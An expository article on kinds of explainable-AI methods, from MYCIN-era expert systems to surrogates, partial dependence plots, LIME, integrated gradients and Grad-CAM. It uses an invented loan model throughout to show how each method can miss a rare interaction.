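# Kinds of Explainable AI Methods, and Why People Ask for Explanations of Unusual Outputs

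## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for telling people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system behaves in general. Those who want such explanations include developers, professionals who work with the system, regulators, and people affected by its decisions.

A *model* here is a rule that turns inputs into an output. Researchers call each input a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, a pixel in an image or a word in a document. The *output* may be a number, a category or a stretch of text. People in machine learning often call it a "prediction" even when it isn't about the future. Molnar's *Terminology* describes the prediction as the model's "guess" at the target, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. The rule comes from a training procedure rather than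 being written by hand. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that a model can have an internal state of millions of interdependent values, which may be more than any person can comprehend. Such a model is usually called a *black box*. The definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that the decision process is opaque "for stakeholders", so the same model can be a black box to a customer but clear to the engineer who built it. A model can also be a black box because it is secret. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who distinguishes algorithms that their owners keep confidential from algorithms that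 experts understand but that are too complex for a layperson. Mueller and colleagues expect XAI to help with the complex ones. A confidential algorithm may only need to be disclosed.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

The following model and its numbers are invented. The model decides on loan applications using three features: income in thousands of euros, the number of missed payments, and the age of the applicant's account.

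Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments. The score is reduced by a further 70 if the account is under a year old and income is above 100.

A score of 50 or more brings approval. Here is what happens to two applicants.

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Account | Working | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | Old | 50 + 20 − 10 | 60 | Approved |
| B | 120 | 0 | New | 50 + 60 − 0 − 70 | 40 | Refused |

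B looks like the better customer because B earns three times what A earns and has never missed a payment. Anyone who had watched the model score customers with older accounts would have learned that income raises the score and missed payments lower it, and would have predicted a score of 110 for B, far above the threshold.

The last part of the formula abruptly upsets that expectation. A new customer with no missed payments scores 100 at an income of 100 but only 30.5 at an income of 101, and does not get back to 50 until income reaches 140. A new account and a high income lower the score only in combination, so a person who studied the features one at a time could miss the effect entirely. A large machine-learned model may contain many such combinations, with no short formula that shows them. Anyone can do the loan model's arithmetic, and can therefore check an explanation method's output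 for B against what actually happened.

### Three things that could count as explaining B's refusal

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions usually involve a contrast, as in "why refused rather than approved?" Miller also notes that the word can mean the answer itself, the process of working out the causes and choosing among them, or the process of conveying them to somebody. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the many ways of exchanging information about how a model functions or about the grounds for a decision. In that looser sense, the bank could give B at least three different explanations.

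It could hand over the formula, which would be a complete and accurate *description of the process*, but the same one for every applicant. B would still have to put in the numbers to find out what went wrong.

It could instead give the *causes of this one decision*, which are that the account was new and the income was above 100. Together these triggered a deduction of 70. By the common test, which Miller traces to Hume, something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. B's new account passes this test, because with an older account B would have scored 110 and been approved. The income above 100 also passes, because B would have been approved with an income of exactly 100. B's clean payment record fails. Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes only "causal attribution". In his view, it becomes an explanation when someone selects from it what the listener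 needs.

The bank could also offer a *justification*, a reason for thinking the decision a good one. It may have found that people who open an account and immediately declare a large income are often lying about it, which would justify the 70-point deduction for having both a new account and a high income. Or the deduction may come from a handful of unlucky loans in the training data and reflect nothing real. The formula would be identical in both cases. As Miller defines it, a justification need not aim to describe how the decision was actually made, so it can be abused. The bank could tell B a persuasive story about fraud to defend a deduction that came from noise. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a medical system that cites the excellent physicians who contributed to it as a reason to trust it. This appeal to authority may win users over while teaching them nothing about where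 the system is weak.

Some recent work uses a separate term for justification. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI in the study of tissue samples, uses seven separate terms and takes "justifiability" and "contestability" from the clinical ethics literature to describe the ability to defend, audit and challenge an output.

### Expert systems and the missing reasons

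Programmers encountered the difference between describing a decision and justifying it some fifty years ago. The leading AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were *expert systems*, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written if–then rules. The best known, MYCIN, advised physicians at Stanford on infections and their treatment. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the team realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program wanted a particular piece of information. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added a second command, HOW.

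In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN explained its reasoning. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal, turned their conditions into new goals, and asked the user for any outside facts it needed. It stored these steps in a "history tree". It answered WHY by moving up the tree from the current question towards the main goal, and HOW by moving down.

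In one sample session, the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays a rule: the organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (weight 0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae* family. Typing WHY again brings up the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. When the physician types HOW about the gram stain, the program shows only that the physician supplied that fact earlier.

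These answers were English translations of the rules the program ran, so there was little doubt about their *fidelity*, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Fidelity was harder to achieve with later methods. The answers covered the process and causes of a particular conclusion, but not the reasons for the rules.

When William Clancey tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students, he discovered how much its rules left out. One rule stated that patients under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule included none of this because MYCIN could give the right advice without it. Clancey adds that physicians who believe and follow such rules very often cannot justify them either, or do so slowly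 and tentatively.

William Swartout met the same obstacle in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. The program could translate its own code into English. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout reproduces an example for a patient with a serum calcium level above 10, in which the steps are to set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add high calcium to the list of reasons. The example omits the medical reason for the reduction. Calcium and digitalis both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be fatal. Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

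In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him their questions aloud. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports three main types of question, though the trial was informal and he did not formally analyze it. Some questions were about the program's method. Others asked for justification. One user wanted to know why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and the answer was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The third type came from confusion over the program's wording. For example, one user wondered whether poor but steady kidney function counted as "stable". A translation of the code could answer only the questions about method.

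To fix this, Swartout had another program write the advisor. That program refined the abstract goal of administering digitalis into increasingly specific steps, using stored medical facts and general principles of treatment. It recorded each refinement, and the justifications came from that record. The approach works only if someone has already written down the medical knowledge in a form the program can use, and it does not answer the questions about wording.

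The vocabulary in this literature varies. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Mueller and colleagues write that early systems made the justification visible but not the explanation, which is nearly the reverse of how Swartout puts it.

By the end of the 1980s, many complaints had accumulated about displaying chains of rules. Gilbert (1989) lists them in *Explanation and dialogue*: the displays followed the layout of the knowledge base, were repetitive, often had the wrong level of detail, and were not adapted to what the user already knew. They helped engineers debug the rules more than they helped the typical user.

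Expert systems then fell out of favour, and research on explanation declined with them. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) dates the field's present name, "explainable AI", to 2004, during this decline.

Interest in explanation returned with machine learning, especially deep neural networks. Mueller and colleagues give two reasons. Users could not tell how the new systems reached their decisions, so they might be unable to defend relying on them, and developers often did not understand how their own systems worked. Explanation had also become harder because a neural network contains no hand-written rules to translate. Mueller and colleagues expected the new systems to have trouble producing even the kind of explanation that people had judged inadequate in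 the early 1980s. Much of the new research instead built simplified approximations of the complex model. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which work well within a certain range but mislead anyone who does not know where that range ends. Someone therefore has to check an approximation against the network, since it can be wrong in a way that a faithful translation of MYCIN's rules could hardly be.

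### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Authors disagree about how interpretability and explainability relate. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature. Some authors treat interpretability as the foundation, so that if people can see how a model works, the model is explainable by default. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Many use the words interchangeably. Zhong proposes defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can draw a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct an account and communicate it to someone else.

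Practitioners also disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who work on language software in industry and universities to define and distinguish the two terms, and found no consensus on what explainability means. The sample is small, but surveys of the field show a similar lack of consensus. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines an interpretable model as one with an obvious link between inputs and outputs, such as a small decision tree, and reserves explainability for explicit descriptions of what informs a decision, but says it will use the two terms loosely.

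Miller simply equates them. That is a sensible policy, because the choice of word reveals little about what a given method does.

### Three questions to ask of any method

Explanation methods can usefully be compared by what they explain, what access to the model they need, and what they produce. A method may explain a single output, such as the refusal of applicant B, or the model's behaviour across all applicants. It may need only the ability to submit applications and see the results, or it may need the model's formula (in a neural network, the internal values). It may produce a number for each feature, a rule, a comparable past case, or a change to the application that would have altered the outcome.

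The bank's options for giving B an explanation differ on all three counts. Giving B the formula explains the whole model, requires full access to it, and provides an equation. Telling B that the application would have been approved if the account were older explains one decision in a sentence, and someone who had never seen the formula could discover this by resubmitting the application with only the account's age changed.

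## Explaining one decision or the whole model

A *local explanation* accounts for one output for one input, such as the refusal of applicant B. A *global explanation* accounts for how a model behaves over all its inputs. A *cohort explanation* falls between the two and covers a group of similar cases, such as all applicants with a new account.

Authors agree more about "local" than about "global". *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) describes a global explanation as complete and valid for any instance. Molnar's *Methods Overview* uses a looser definition, in which global methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. The loan formula meets the stricter definition. Most methods called "global" meet only Molnar's, and an average may not describe any individual case. Molnar recommends local methods for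 studying unusual predictions.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define the stricter reading mathematically. They call a set of features a *sufficient reason* for an output if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. B's income and account age form such a set, because an income of 120 and a new account give a score of at most 40 even with no missed payments. For A, the set is income and missed payments, because account age makes no difference at an income of 40. A global sufficient reason has to work for every possible applicant, and in the loan model only the set of all three features does.

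### A surrogate that is right 99.5% of the time

When a model has no readable formula, one option is to fit a simple model that imitates it, called a *surrogate model*. A global surrogate imitates the complex model across all its inputs. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* gives the procedure, using car insurance as its example. The modeler trains the complex model, runs it on a new dataset, and then trains an interpretable model, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, to reproduce its predictions. Because the surrogate is trained on those predictions rather than on real outcomes, such as who crashed or repaid a loan, it describes the complex model's behavior and not the world. Its fidelity, or how closely it matches the complex model, is often measured as the share of decisions on which the two agree.

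Suppose the bank treats the loan model as a black box and arrives at this surrogate:

Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments.

Suppose also that 1 applicant in 200 has both a new account and an income above 100. The surrogate gives the other 199 exactly the same score as the model, so the two agree on at least 99.5% of decisions. The figure may be higher, because some of the remaining applicants get the same decision from both. For example, someone with a new account, no missed payments and an income of 150 scores 55 from the model and 125 from the surrogate, and passes under both.

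The surrogate gives B 110 and predicts approval, while the model gives 40 and refuses. An analyst who consulted only the surrogate would find no reason for the refusal and might suspect a clerical error, because the surrogate captures only the general pattern and B is an exception to it. High average fidelity therefore does little to help someone asking about an exception.

Comparing the surrogate's scores with the model's, instead of comparing their decisions, would hardly reveal the error either. An error of 70 points for 1 applicant in 200 gives a mean squared error of 24.5. If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 25, the surrogate still accounts for about 96% of their variance.

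In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that if an explanation model is wrong 10% of the time, users cannot tell which explanations to trust. An explanation model can also match the original model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Rudin would rather call explanation models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

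A surrogate's errors may also fall mainly on one group. If recent immigrants made up 1 in 50 of the bank's applicants, and a quarter of them had both a new account and a high income, they would account for all of the 1 in 200 applicants with that combination. The surrogate would still match the model for at least 99.5% of applicants overall, but could match it for as few as 75% of recent immigrants.

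Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained two kinds of global surrogate on two kinds of black box. The worst case was for bar exam candidates grouped by race, where agreement for one group was 13.5 percentage points below the average. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the shortfall was 1.5 points or less. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, and giving every group equal weight in the surrogate's training data did not reliably help.

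Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate misstates the gap between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. The bank's surrogate could therefore overstate the approval rate of recent immigrants by up to 25 points, and an auditor who relied on it could miss the disparity.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases where the fit is acceptable and flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Another remedy is to imitate the model only near the case in question. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out that a linear model may not match a complex model everywhere but can still match it closely in the right region. LIME, a widely used local method, works this way. But imitating the model only locally does not guarantee a better fit near the case. *Target-Model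 Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested surrogates for 50 cases close to a neural network's decision boundary. Their average squared error was 0.2025 in the region nearest the case and 0.0589 farther out.

### Partial dependence

A *partial dependence plot* shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for income, the bank picks a value, say 120, and sets every applicant's income to 120 while leaving missed payments and account age as they are. It runs the model on these altered applicants and averages the scores. It then repeats the exercise at other incomes and joins the points. For *n* applicants, the height of the curve at income *v* is

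PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all applicants *i* of *f*(*v*, the other features of applicant *i*),

where *f* is the model.

Suppose 1 applicant in 10 has a new account, 1 in 20 earns more than 100, and the two are independent, which gives the 1 in 200 used above. Suppose also that applicants with new accounts and those with old ones both average 0.5 missed payments.

| Income set to | Average score, old accounts | Average score, new accounts | Partial dependence |
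|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 101 | 95.5 | 25.5 | 88.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 35 | 98 |

The curve climbs, dips by 6.5 points just past 100, and climbs again. No applicant's score follows this pattern, because passing 100 lowers a new customer's score by 70 points and an old customer's by nothing, and the plot averages the drop over everyone. At B's income, the plot shows a score of 98, well above the threshold of 50.

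Averages can also hide opposing effects. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* explains that if a feature raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half, the curve may be flat, and a reader may conclude that the feature does nothing. *Effector* (2024), which presents software for such plots, uses the term "aggregation bias" for global effects that mislead because individual effects differ from their average.

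The method also uses combinations of features that few real people have. In Molnar's example, a plot of how height affects a model's predictions of walking speed combines a height of two metres with weights under 50 kilograms. Similarly, if most of the bank's new customers were students, setting their income to 120 would create applicants of a kind that rarely exists, yet their scores would affect the size of the dip.

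One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each applicant, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these. In the bank's data, 9 curves in 10 would rise steadily and 1 in 10 would drop by 70 points at an income of 100. The curves would make the drop obvious but would not show that account age caused it. Separate partial dependence plots for old and new accounts would show this.

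### Groups of similar cases

Splitting the data like this turns a global method into a cohort method. Molnar calls the results "group-wise" or "regional". *ReasonX* (2026) uses a narrower definition that also requires members of a group to share the same prediction. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that a cohort explanation can count as global if one treats the subgroup as the whole population, or as local if one collects explanations of its individual members. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines a continuous measure of how global an explanation method is.

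The quality of a cohort explanation depends on where the cohort's boundaries are drawn. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions, for instance with a decision tree, and computes explanations within each. If one region contained exactly the applicants with a new account and an income above 100, the 70-point deduction would apply to everyone in it, and the group's explanation would fit B. That region would be hard to find because a sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about five of its members.

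In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) group cases by which features matter to their predictions rather than by their inputs. For each case, their method measures how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. It then groups cases with similar results and explains each case by its group's averages.

They propose this partly because popular local methods are less local than they look. For example, a model might use features 1 and 2 when a switch is off, and features 3 and 4 when it is on. Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values, a standard way of dividing an output among the features, can give feature 3 credit even when the switch is off, because the calculation also averages over inputs where the switch is on. In the loan model, applicant A would get a fraction of a point for having an old account, although account age cannot affect the output for anyone with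 an income of 40.

### Adding up local explanations

Another way to get a global picture is to explain many decisions one at a time and combine the results. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of models for lung cancer, charts how each feature moved each patient's prediction away from the average. It then ranks the features by the average size of these shifts across all patients, ignoring their direction. This keeps positive and negative shifts from cancelling out, but the ranking doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predictions.

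The average also combines an effect's size with how common it is. Suppose a local method records how many points each applicant lost because of missed payments and because of a new account. Missed payments lower scores by 5 points on average. A new account lowers the score of 1 applicant in 200 by 70 points and doesn't affect the rest, for an average of 0.35. Account age therefore ranks far below missed payments globally, even though it was decisive for B. The average would be the same if the model took 0.35 points from every applicant.

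*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) avoids this by plotting a dot for every person instead of a bar for the average. In a model of mortality risk, the dots for many medical tests formed long tails, which meant that a feature with low global importance could greatly affect the predictions for a few people. The tails always pointed towards higher risk. In the bank's version of the plot, B would be one of a few dots far from the rest.

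Keeping the features separate can also expose faults that a single overall measure misses. In the same work, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data used by a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was clear when they divided the error among the features and plotted one room's share.

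*ExplainReduce* (2025) reduces many local explanations to a small set that together approximate the whole model, rather than averaging them. For the loan model, two formulas would be enough, one with the deduction and one without. But a procedure that selects formulas for their average fit may drop the one that applies to 1 applicant in 200, because keeping it barely improves that fit.

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) proves that a set of properties other researchers had proposed for importance scores conflicts with the natural expectation that a feature's global importance is the average of its local importances. It would be confusing if age were crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant to every borrower. The properties require scoring a feature by the most it adds to any combination of other features, and the maximum of an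 average can differ from the average of the maximums. If a feature adds 1 to combination S and 0 to combination T for one borrower, and the reverse for another, its local importance is 1 for both. Averaged over the two borrowers, though, it adds only 0.5 to either combination, so its global importance is 0.5. Other scoring rules avoid this particular conflict, so readers of a global ranking need to know which rule produced it.

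### What B's explanation leaves open

Even a good explanation of B's refusal reveals little about how the model treats anyone else. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its example of a local question, and notes that answers to such questions do not lead to a global understanding of the system.

This matters most when someone suspects discrimination. Missed payments played no part in B's refusal, but two more would have lowered A's score to 40, and A would have been refused the loan. Similarly, the model may use gender even if gender made no difference to B. Bassan and colleagues count a feature as globally redundant only if it is redundant for every possible input. A single case can still show that the model uses gender, if changing only the applicant's gender reverses the decision. But it cannot reveal a disparity between groups, because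 that depends on approval rates. B's explanation would be the same whether the deduction fell evenly on all customers or almost entirely on recent immigrants.

The explanation also does not show how reliable the rule is. It would be the same whether nearly all the applicants refused under that rule would have repaid their loans or hardly any would have.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) notes that accumulated local explanations can gradually reveal a model's global tendencies. Evidence about rules that rarely apply builds up slowly. An auditor who explained 200 randomly chosen decisions would still have a 37% chance of never seeing an applicant like B.

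### A large decision tree

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, but each prediction uses only 20 of the questions. Molnar accepts the list of answers as an explanation of the prediction, but would call only very short trees, if any, entirely interpretable. Whether a large tree is understandable therefore depends on whether someone wants to understand one case or the whole model.

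People differ in whether they prefer local or global explanations. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared the two in a healthcare setting. Eleven participants strongly preferred local explanations and 16 strongly preferred global ones, though both groups found the global ones wordy. The other 22 had weaker preferences but rated the global explanations highest.

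Even the path for one case may include checks that aren't needed to determine the output. If a tree for the loan model began by checking for missed payments, B's clean record would be on the path, although the application would have been rejected whatever the record. Bassan and colleagues report that trimming a path to the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to finish in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist for the global version, because a global sufficient reason must include every feature that ever affects the output and needs no others. For a large tree, that may be nearly all the features, which is of little help to a person trying to understand the model.

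## Methods that need access to the model and methods that do not

A bank that expects to have to explain its refusals can choose a model that people can read, or it can choose the model that predicts best and study it afterwards. Readable models, such as the loan formula and short decision trees, have *ante-hoc explainability*, which means that their designers built them to be understandable. To study a model after training, an analyst uses a *post-hoc method*, such as a surrogate or a partial dependence plot. Molnar's *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* uses "intrinsic" for ante-hoc and adds that post-hoc methods also work on readable models.

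Post-hoc methods differ in what they need. A *model-agnostic method* uses only inputs and outputs, and so works on any model. A *model-specific method* relies on the internal structure of one class of models, such as the layers of a neural network. (Taxonomies disagree about where some methods belong, LIME among them.)

### Three kinds of access to B's refusal

An analyst who has the formula needs only to find the 70-point deduction and check its two conditions against B's application, but this works only because the formula is short.

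Another analyst might have only the model's *gradient* at B, which is how fast the score changes with small changes in each feature. The gradient is +0.5 points per thousand euros of income and −10 per missed payment. It is zero for account age, because B's account would still be under a year old after a few more days and would get the same 70-point deduction. The gradient is therefore correct but doesn't reveal the cause of the refusal. Extending it to an income of 100 predicts a score of 30, but the model gives 100.

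A third analyst can only submit applications and look at the scores.

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| B unchanged | 40 | Refused |
| Income 110 | 35 | Refused |
| Income 130 | 45 | Refused |
| One missed payment | 30 | Refused |
| Income 100 | 100 | Approved |
| Account over a year old | 110 | Approved |

The first four rows fit the gradient exactly, so an analyst who stopped there would know no more than the gradient shows. Only a query that changes the account's age, or lowers income to 100 or less, reveals the deduction. One more query, for an old account with an income of 100, also returns a score of 100. Account age therefore makes no difference at that income, although it changes the score by 70 points at an income of 120, which shows that the two conditions work together. At most four further queries between 100 and 110 then locate the income threshold to the nearest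 thousand, provided there is only one.

That is easy with three features. A model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, and an analyst who doesn't know which pair matters has to search through them.

### LIME

The best-known way to automate the search is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which is designed to explain a prediction by any model. LIME works in four steps.

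1. Perturb the input many times. LIME deletes random words from a text, greys out patches of an image, or draws new values for the columns of a table.
2. Query the model on each altered input.
3. Weight each result by how close the altered input is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g*, out of a family *G*, that minimises

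*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = the sum over all samples *z* of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *f* is the model under study and *z*′ is a simplified description of the sample, such as a list of which words remain. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to *K* features and to infinity for more than *K*. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the sample and the original input and σ is the *kernel width*. If σ is small, only very close samples count. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so LIME picks *K* features with Lasso, a standard selection procedure, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

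In one demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are fragments of message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, a pattern that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

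For B, the answer depends on how far LIME perturbs. Suppose it keeps the account new and the payment record clean, spreads incomes evenly from 120 − *h* to 120 + *h*, and gives them all equal weight (a simpler stand-in for the smooth kernel). The least-squares slope is the covariance of score and income divided by the variance of income. For any *h* above 20, that comes to

0.5 − 52.5 × (*h*² − 400) / *h*³.

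| *h* | Incomes sampled | Fitted effect of 1,000 euros more |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 to 135 | +0.50 |
| 40 | 80 to 160 | −0.48 |
| 100 | 20 to 220 | 0.00 |
| 120 | 0 to 240 | +0.07 |

Income therefore appears to help B, hurt B, or make no difference, depending on which samples the line is fitted to. Each line is the best fit to its own samples. The line fitted to the narrow range reproduces the gradient but misses the drop. The line fitted to samples reaching down to 80 picks up the drop, but a reader would wrongly take it to mean that a slightly higher income would hurt B.

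Varying the account's age as well can fix the explanation. If all sampled incomes stay above 100, LIME gives a new account a coefficient of exactly −70. If the sampled incomes instead follow those of the bank's applicants, of whom 1 in 20 earns more than 100, and all samples count equally, the coefficient shrinks to −3.5 because the deduction applies to so few samples.

LIME's standard software for tables tends towards the second case. According to Molnar's chapter *LIME*, the software samples around the centre of the training data rather than around the instance being explained, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this width, the weighting formula in Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives a sample that resembles the instance on no feature about 41% of the weight of one that resembles it on every feature.

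The software also sorts each numerical feature into four equal-sized bins, and Garreau and von Luxburg prove that any two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the top quarter of incomes starts at 60, B gets the same explanation as a new customer with an income of 90 and a clean record, who scores 95 and gets the loan.

They also found that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and LIME ignores features the model doesn't use. But even for a linear model, a setting can spoil the result. In one experiment on a linear model with ten features, changing from four bins to five pushed every coefficient close to zero. In a model trained on wine data, changing the kernel width flipped the sign of a coefficient.

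Other papers describe the same problem. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that a kernel width of 0.1 produced coefficients of zero for a wine classifier. In a synthetic example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), narrow and wide kernels gave matching explanations deep inside a class but significantly different ones near its boundary.

Advice on choosing the kernel width conflicts. Garreau and von Luxburg favour large widths, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or flip. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that smaller widths recovered the true structure more clearly in a simulation, and adds that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted. *Green LIME* (2025) recommends a small width for a highly non-linear model, but an analyst who needs LIME usually doesn't know how non-linear the model is. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and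 colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many variants, still lists fidelity and stability among the method's challenges. A LIME explanation is hard to interpret without its sampling range and kernel width, and trying several widths is a reasonable minimum.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Methods that use a network's internals don't require guessing at a neighbourhood, but they have their own requirements. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from a failure of plain gradients. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. This makes *x* appear irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

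Their method, *integrated gradients*, compares the input *x* with a reference input *x*′, the *baseline*, which might be an all-black image. It moves along the straight line from baseline to input and accumulates the gradient on the way. The contribution of feature *i* to the output of a network *F* is

(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives *x* a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

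According to a footnote, the function has to be continuous, and the loan model isn't. Suppose the baseline is a new customer with no missed payments and an income of 80, who scores 90. B scores 40, so the contributions should total −50. But the gradient for income is +0.5 on both sides of the threshold, so the method credits income with 40 × 0.5 = +20. The missing −70 comes from the jump, where there is no gradient to accumulate.

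A neural network that had learned the same rule would probably have a very steep slope in place of the jump, and integrated gradients would detect it if the steps were small enough. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. With 20 evenly spaced points between incomes of 80 and 120, the calculation could miss a fall that happened entirely between 100 and 101. Completeness provides a check, because the contributions would then not add up to −50.

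Integrated gradients works on any model with suitable gradients. *Grad-CAM* has a narrower range: convolutional neural networks, which people mostly use for images. The layers of such a network contain *feature maps*, grids that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the maps *Aᵏ* from the last convolutional layer. For a class such as "cat", they calculate how much the class score would change with each cell of a map and average this over the map to get a weight *αₖ*. The heat map is then

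ReLU(Σ *αₖAᵏ*),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving only the regions that count in favour of the class.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the cat and dog classes each cover the matching animal. The maps are coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for one common network, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that the maps don't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Multiplying the map by the result of a finer-grained method highlights the cat's stripes.

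Access to a model's internals also saves time. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. LIME, which works without that access, took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes per image on what was then a large network. Researchers have developed other model-specific methods for examining the internals of language models.

### Rudin's case for readable models

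All these methods explain existing black-box models. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail or medical treatment, designers should instead build models that are explainable by design.

The argument begins with fidelity. An explanation of a black box cannot match the model everywhere, because one that did could replace it. This is persuasive about surrogates, but some statements about single cases are exactly true. For example, the bank would have approved B with an older account, and learning more about the model would not change that. Rudin has a separate objection to explanations of this kind. Several changes may each reverse a decision, and the useful one is whichever is easiest for the applicant, which the lender doesn't know. B, for example, could either wait a year or earn another 20,000 euros.

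Rudin also argues that even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. In one example, heat maps for a photograph of a husky look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

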